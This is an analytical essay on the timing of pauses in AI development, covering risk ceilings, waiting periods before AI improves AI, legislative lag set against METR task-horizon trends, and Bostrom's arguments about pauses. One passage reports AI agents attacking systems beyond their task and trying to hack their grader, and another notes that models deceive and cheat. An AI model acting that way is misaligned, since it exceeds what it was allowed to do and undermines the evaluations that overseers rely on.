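Researchers would have to halve the hazard of the final AI almost six times to bring it under the ceiling. If companies used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the promises to meet the ceiling and the deadline can both hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

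One plan is for a company to spend the first year only on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company needs only an eighth of its computing power for development instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers get no service for two and a half years. Whether any plan would work at productivity between 57% and 69% is an open question.

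### Three checks on a pause

In the model, a pause with a given length and start date must meet three conditions to keep both promises. First, the hazard must not have exceeded the ceiling before the pause. Second, the danger of running the current AI must be no higher than the ceiling when the pause starts. Research then reduces that danger, so it stays below the ceiling throughout the pause. Third, the pause must be long enough for research to keep the hazard under the ceiling afterwards, but no longer than the deadline allows.

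If safety knowledge keeps its full value as AI improves,

shortest pause = ln(highest later hazard / ceiling) / monthly gain in knowledge

When a company moves its development computing into safety research, the monthly gain is 0.186. The shortest pause is therefore ln(1.20/0.049)/0.186, or about 17 months. The deadline allows only 12 months, so the pause fails the third check no matter when it starts. A 12-month pause could meet a ceiling of about 0.13.

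*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also tests a case where stronger AI makes safety research up to three times as productive, but half of the knowledge gained early is lost by the end. The table shows when a 12-month pause could start.

| Ceiling per month | Starting dates that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| 0.049 | none |
| 0.15 | months 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 0.30 | from month 8.5 |
| 0.50 | any time before month 17.2 |

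With a ceiling of 0.15, a pause that starts before month 13.5 fails the third check because too much of the knowledge gained during it is lost before the most dangerous stage. A pause that starts after month 15.8 is too late because the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. That leaves a window of about ten weeks. If an order to pause took three months to take effect, the regulator would have to give it between months 10.5 and 12.8, before the window opened.

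A pause that comes too late to keep the promise can still reduce the total risk. In the basic scenario, the hazard passes the 0.049 ceiling after 13.1 months, but a pause with more safety research still lowers the total risk if it starts before month 16.7. After that, running a dangerous AI for longer adds more risk than the research removes. The month 16.7 cutoff assumes the company keeps its current AI running during the pause. If it could safely shut the AI down, a later pause might still help.

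### Why the two models disagree

In the basic scenario of the risk-ceiling model, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Making later research three times as productive does not change the best starting time. If half of early knowledge is also lost, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

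Bostrom prefers a late pause because, in his main model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. A company can therefore build the system, then wait and study it before launch. In the risk-ceiling model, every month of operation and every step up in capability carries some danger, so safety knowledge is useful from the beginning. Bostrom finds that the best pause would be shorter if systems close to AGI made the world more dangerous before the launch.

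A recent incident suggests that systems can do harm before anyone decides to launch them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a group of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says the damage was minimal but worries that a similar but more capable group could cause a catastrophe. If companies cannot safely contain a system while they study it, a plan to pause only after building it is much less appealing.

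### Margins in company policies and the EU code

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set a numerical margin for its tests of dangerous capabilities. The company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It would design the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the danger to appear. If a model narrowly avoided a warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the expected danger level by a factor of 1.5. If effective compute doubled every six months, this margin would leave about three and a half months for errors and delays.

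Later versions relied more on judgement. In the 2024 version, the company kept the fourfold trigger for full testing but asked staff to forecast whether a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In the third version, published in February 2026, it withdrew its earlier promise to stop whenever its safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its competitors did. A forecast can reflect new evidence, while a fixed factor of six may be too large or too small. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company has kept to a fixed factor, and a fixed factor is harder to relax under commercial pressure.

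Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people may get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, which helps when assessors understate their margin of error.

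The code gives no number for the margin. A single number would make little sense for risks as different as cyberattacks and loss of control. But without one, two companies can both say they have followed the code while accepting very different chances of stopping too late. Regulators could see the difference if each company stated its best estimate and its margin separately.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

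Amodei has also proposed a way to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this proposal and Anthropic's own commitment to wait 14 days. Anthropic's wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

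The restriction covers research to make AI more capable, so a company could still use the new model for safety research during the wait. The company would also have time to test each model before using it to build the next. This works if the tests reveal the danger before the wait ends.

The proposed waiting period is much less effective as a way to gain time. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one held back. If the delay kept growing at the rate these two figures imply, gaining a year would take a wait of roughly six months.

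Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait alone would not provide that much time. For the 14-day version, Häggström estimates a total gain of 84 days if six more generations of models remain before people lose control and companies make no progress during the waits.

The effect of such a rule on the danger is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a similar but much stronger rule, under which companies do their research with an AI model from 21 months earlier. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because companies spend more time running dangerous models late in development. When the lag is set to use up a year of lead in each of ten versions of the paper's model, the change in the chance of catastrophe ranges from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36.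 Pausing development and moving the freed computing power into safety research lowers the chance in all ten versions, by 21 to 68 points.

### How far AI may advance before a law takes effect

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that task horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's task horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

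Members of the US Congress are discussing a draft law, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's rate, 18 months is five doublings:

2^(18/3.6) = 2⁵ = 32

If the trend continued, models would therefore be able to do tasks 32 times as long by the time most of the law applied. METR found that public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so the horizon would reach 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. If Congress first took a year to pass the law, the total lag would be 30 months and the horizon would grow more than 300-fold. To have the rules in force before models reached a certain horizon, legislators would have to pass the law when the horizon was about 3% of that length.

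Task length does not measure danger. A model that can work alone for months may be harmless if it does what people want, while one with a much shorter horizon may be able to help someone make a weapon. Danger could rise faster or more slowly than task length. In the risk-ceiling scenario, for example, the monthly hazard at full speed rises about 255-fold in 18 months, but that increase comes from the scenario's assumptions. The figure of 32 shows how much one measure of ability could change while a law takes effect, and the trend may not last.

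A shorter lag would leave more time to decide. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Lawmakers could shorten the lag by preparing ways to inspect companies and limit their computing power before deciding whether to use them. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Preparing such tools early would help with a late pause as well as an immediate one.

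### Driving in fog

Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that they can hardly see their own hand. Häggström first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after learning of the 14-day wait thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop the car.

Whether slowing down is enough depends on how far the driver can see. With a one-second reaction and the same brakes as in the earlier driving example, the car needs about 88 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 79 metres from 85 and 33 metres from 50. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 km/h is enough, but slowing to 85 is not. If the driver can see only a hand's length ahead, any useful speed is too fast, and a slower car would still go over the edge a little later.

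Extra time can also help if researchers use it to find out where the danger lies. Amodei thinks current models make this possible. He argues that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could teach researchers little about how to control powerful AI. Studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. But that is also a reason to slow down now, and it does not show that development has to continue in the meantime, since researchers could study existing models during a halt.

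In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives other reasons not to stop, calling a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason, about rivals, would be much weaker if everyone stopped together. The second has the same basis as Bostrom's model. The third depends on whether Anthropic would notice in time that it was wrong.

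METR's work gives some reason to doubt that it would. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Companies that cannot rely on a warning should set a limit on capability in advance, as should the tank operator with an unreliable detector.

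Slowing AI development can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research doesn't advance in the extra time. In the risk-ceiling model, limiting the computing power for AI development can stretch the 18-month period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies run each dangerous model for longer. A government that limits computing power should also check that safety research is making progress.

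### Pauses that come too early or never end

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that the pause comes too early. People may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would do more good. Computer chips and training methods may also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends.

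The objection is stronger against a pause in 2023 than against one now, if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models. In the risk-ceiling model, an early pause can reduce the danger more than a later one if the knowledge it produces still applies to stronger models. Researchers could partly test whether it does by measuring how well safety methods developed on older models work on newer ones.

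The danger of a sudden leap when a pause ends depends on what the pause covers. If a government stops only the largest training runs, companies can keep buying chips and improving their methods, and may advance very quickly afterward. A broader pause would reduce this problem but would be harder to enforce. Lifting the pause in stages, with tests after each, would also help.

Bostrom's other main worry is that a short pause could become permanent. People may keep putting off a launch, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. Or the decision may always belong to healthy, fairly young people, who have good reason to wait a few more decades. By then, other people of the same age will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks a permanent pause is more likely when a single body controls the timing than when several developers compete. A pause by a leading company ends when its rivals catch up,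 whereas a strictly enforced international ban leaves nowhere for development to continue.

In Bostrom's model, whether a pause benefits people now alive depends on the chance that it becomes permanent. If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, waiting nine years gives 774, and never launching gives only 40. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 10%. If the risk falls by 20% a year, the limit is about 35%. The limit could be much higher for someone who cares most about humanity's survival, since people who never build superintelligence can still have descendants.

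As with other halts, it helps to decide in advance what would end the pause. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a certain level. That level stays the same when people repeat the calculation later, so they have no reason to keep moving the date. In practice, someone has to estimate the risk. If the tests are unreliable, officials may lift the pause too soon or keep it in place because nobody can prove that AI is safe. Research on better tests would help with both problems and can start before any pause does.
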